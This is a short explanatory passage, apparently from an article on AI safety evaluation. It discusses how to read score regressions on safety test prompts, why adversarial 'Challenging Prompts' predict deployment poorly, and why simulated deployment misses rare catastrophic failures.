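A regression, meaning a worse score than the baseline, is useful for a similar reason. If a new version breaks the standard on 12 of 400 prompts and the old one broke it on 6, the difference could be chance (p is about 0.15 for independent results). But a developer can read all 12 responses in an hour, and might find that half come from one easily fixed fault. Acting on a false alarm wastes little time here, whereas trusting a false gain could lead someone to remove a safeguard.

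In OpenAI's results, the Challenging Prompts predicted the wrong direction for large changes almost half the time, so a worse score on them is weak evidence that ordinary users will see more violations. It could still mean that the model has become easier to break under pressure, which matters most for failures that are rare and severe. Simulated deployment is poorly suited to finding those failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore want developers to keep using deliberately difficult tests as well.
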